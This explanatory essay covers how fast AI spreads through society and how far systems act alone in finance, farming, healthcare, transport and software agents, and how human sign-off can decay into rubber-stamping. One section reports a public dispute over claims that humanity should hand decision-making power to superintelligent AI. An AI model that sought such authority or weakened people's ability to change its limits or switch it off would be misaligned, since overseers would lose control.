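In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it and from the spread of those products through society. They argue that this spread depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. In high-stakes work, they expect safety to slow adoption further, because developers have to learn from real use how a system fails and must expand that use gradually to avoid hurting people.

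The case against slow adoption starts with how fast AI is improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many subjects, the best score was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in November 2026. AI can also spread faster than electric motors did, because motors required new factories and a better model can reach a billion people through software they already have. Alipay handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that adoption is slow. People can also bypass gatekeepers, as patients do when they ask a chatbot instead of waiting for an appointment.

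The two sides disagree mainly about what holds adoption back. If the obstacle is unreliable technology, better models should remove it, and they may also make testing cheaper. If the obstacle is time and the need for consent, better models will help much less, because they cannot shorten a 12-month patient follow-up or get a bill out of an Illinois committee. Doctronic's software was apparently still under full physician review at the end of its first term, even though AI models improved enormously that year. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look right wherever the law requires someone's permission, but their argument is weaker where a firm can simply start using a system, as in trading or online shopping.

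### How far systems act alone now

In finance, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms in 2024. Of the firms' AI uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Fully autonomous systems may account for more than 2% of decisions, because the survey counted uses and one trading system can make millions of decisions a day.

About 70% of large American crop farms used automatic steering in 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture, nearly always with a driver in the cab. Milking is more autonomous than crop farming, and city taxis are more autonomous than the rest of road transport. In healthcare, insulin pumps and defibrillators act on their own every day, but prescribing software does not yet appear to.

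For general-purpose agents, the best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Software engineering made up about half of agents' activity on the company's platform for developers, while healthcare and finance each made up a few percent at most. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. These figures are rough, because Claude itself classified the actions from partial records and the data cover only one company's customers.

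### Completing a task or governing society

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of authority. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

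Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

By that distinction, nearly every decision in the four sectors is a task. The distinction is less clear when one system performs the same task for everyone. If most lenders rented one credit model, each refusal would be a task, but the model would in effect set the country's lending policy. A useful test is whether people outside the company can still change the system's limits and switch it off.

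### A signature without a decision

The sectors that legally require human decisions the longest may not be the last where people actually make them. A law can require a doctor to approve every prescription, but it cannot easily ensure that the doctor considers each one. The estimate of 31 reviewers for 100,000 renewals a month assumed three minutes per renewal. At five seconds each, one person could sign them all in 139 hours, which is less than a month's work.

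Something similar has happened without AI. In 2010 an employee of the American lender GMAC admitted to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking them, roughly one per minute of working time. Courts had relied on those signatures as evidence that the signer knew the facts. Other lenders had done much the same, and in 2012 five of the largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

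Professionals can stop approving each decision and still exercise judgment. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. A profession that insists on keeping its sign-off could end up with less control than one that gives it up in return for the time and power to intervene.

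### Signs that resistance is giving way

Some changes would be stronger evidence than another product launch or a confident forecast:

- **Healthcare:** Utah ends prior approval for one group of drugs, and a second state copies its terms. A medical board that helps to write the conditions would be a stronger sign still.
- **Airliners:** EASA accepts a monitoring system as equal to a second pilot, or regulators begin to lengthen duty hours for crews who take turns to sleep.
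- **Taxis and trucks:** Unions start to bargain over retraining, compensation or limits on fleet size instead of opposing every bill.
- **Finance:** Banks stop asking customers to confirm an agent's purchases because the law has settled who pays for mistakes.
- **Farming:** Cal/OSHA approves a new trial with people in the field.

If human review eroded without any change in the law, the data would show reviewers spending less time on each case, handling more cases each, and almost never disagreeing with the software.
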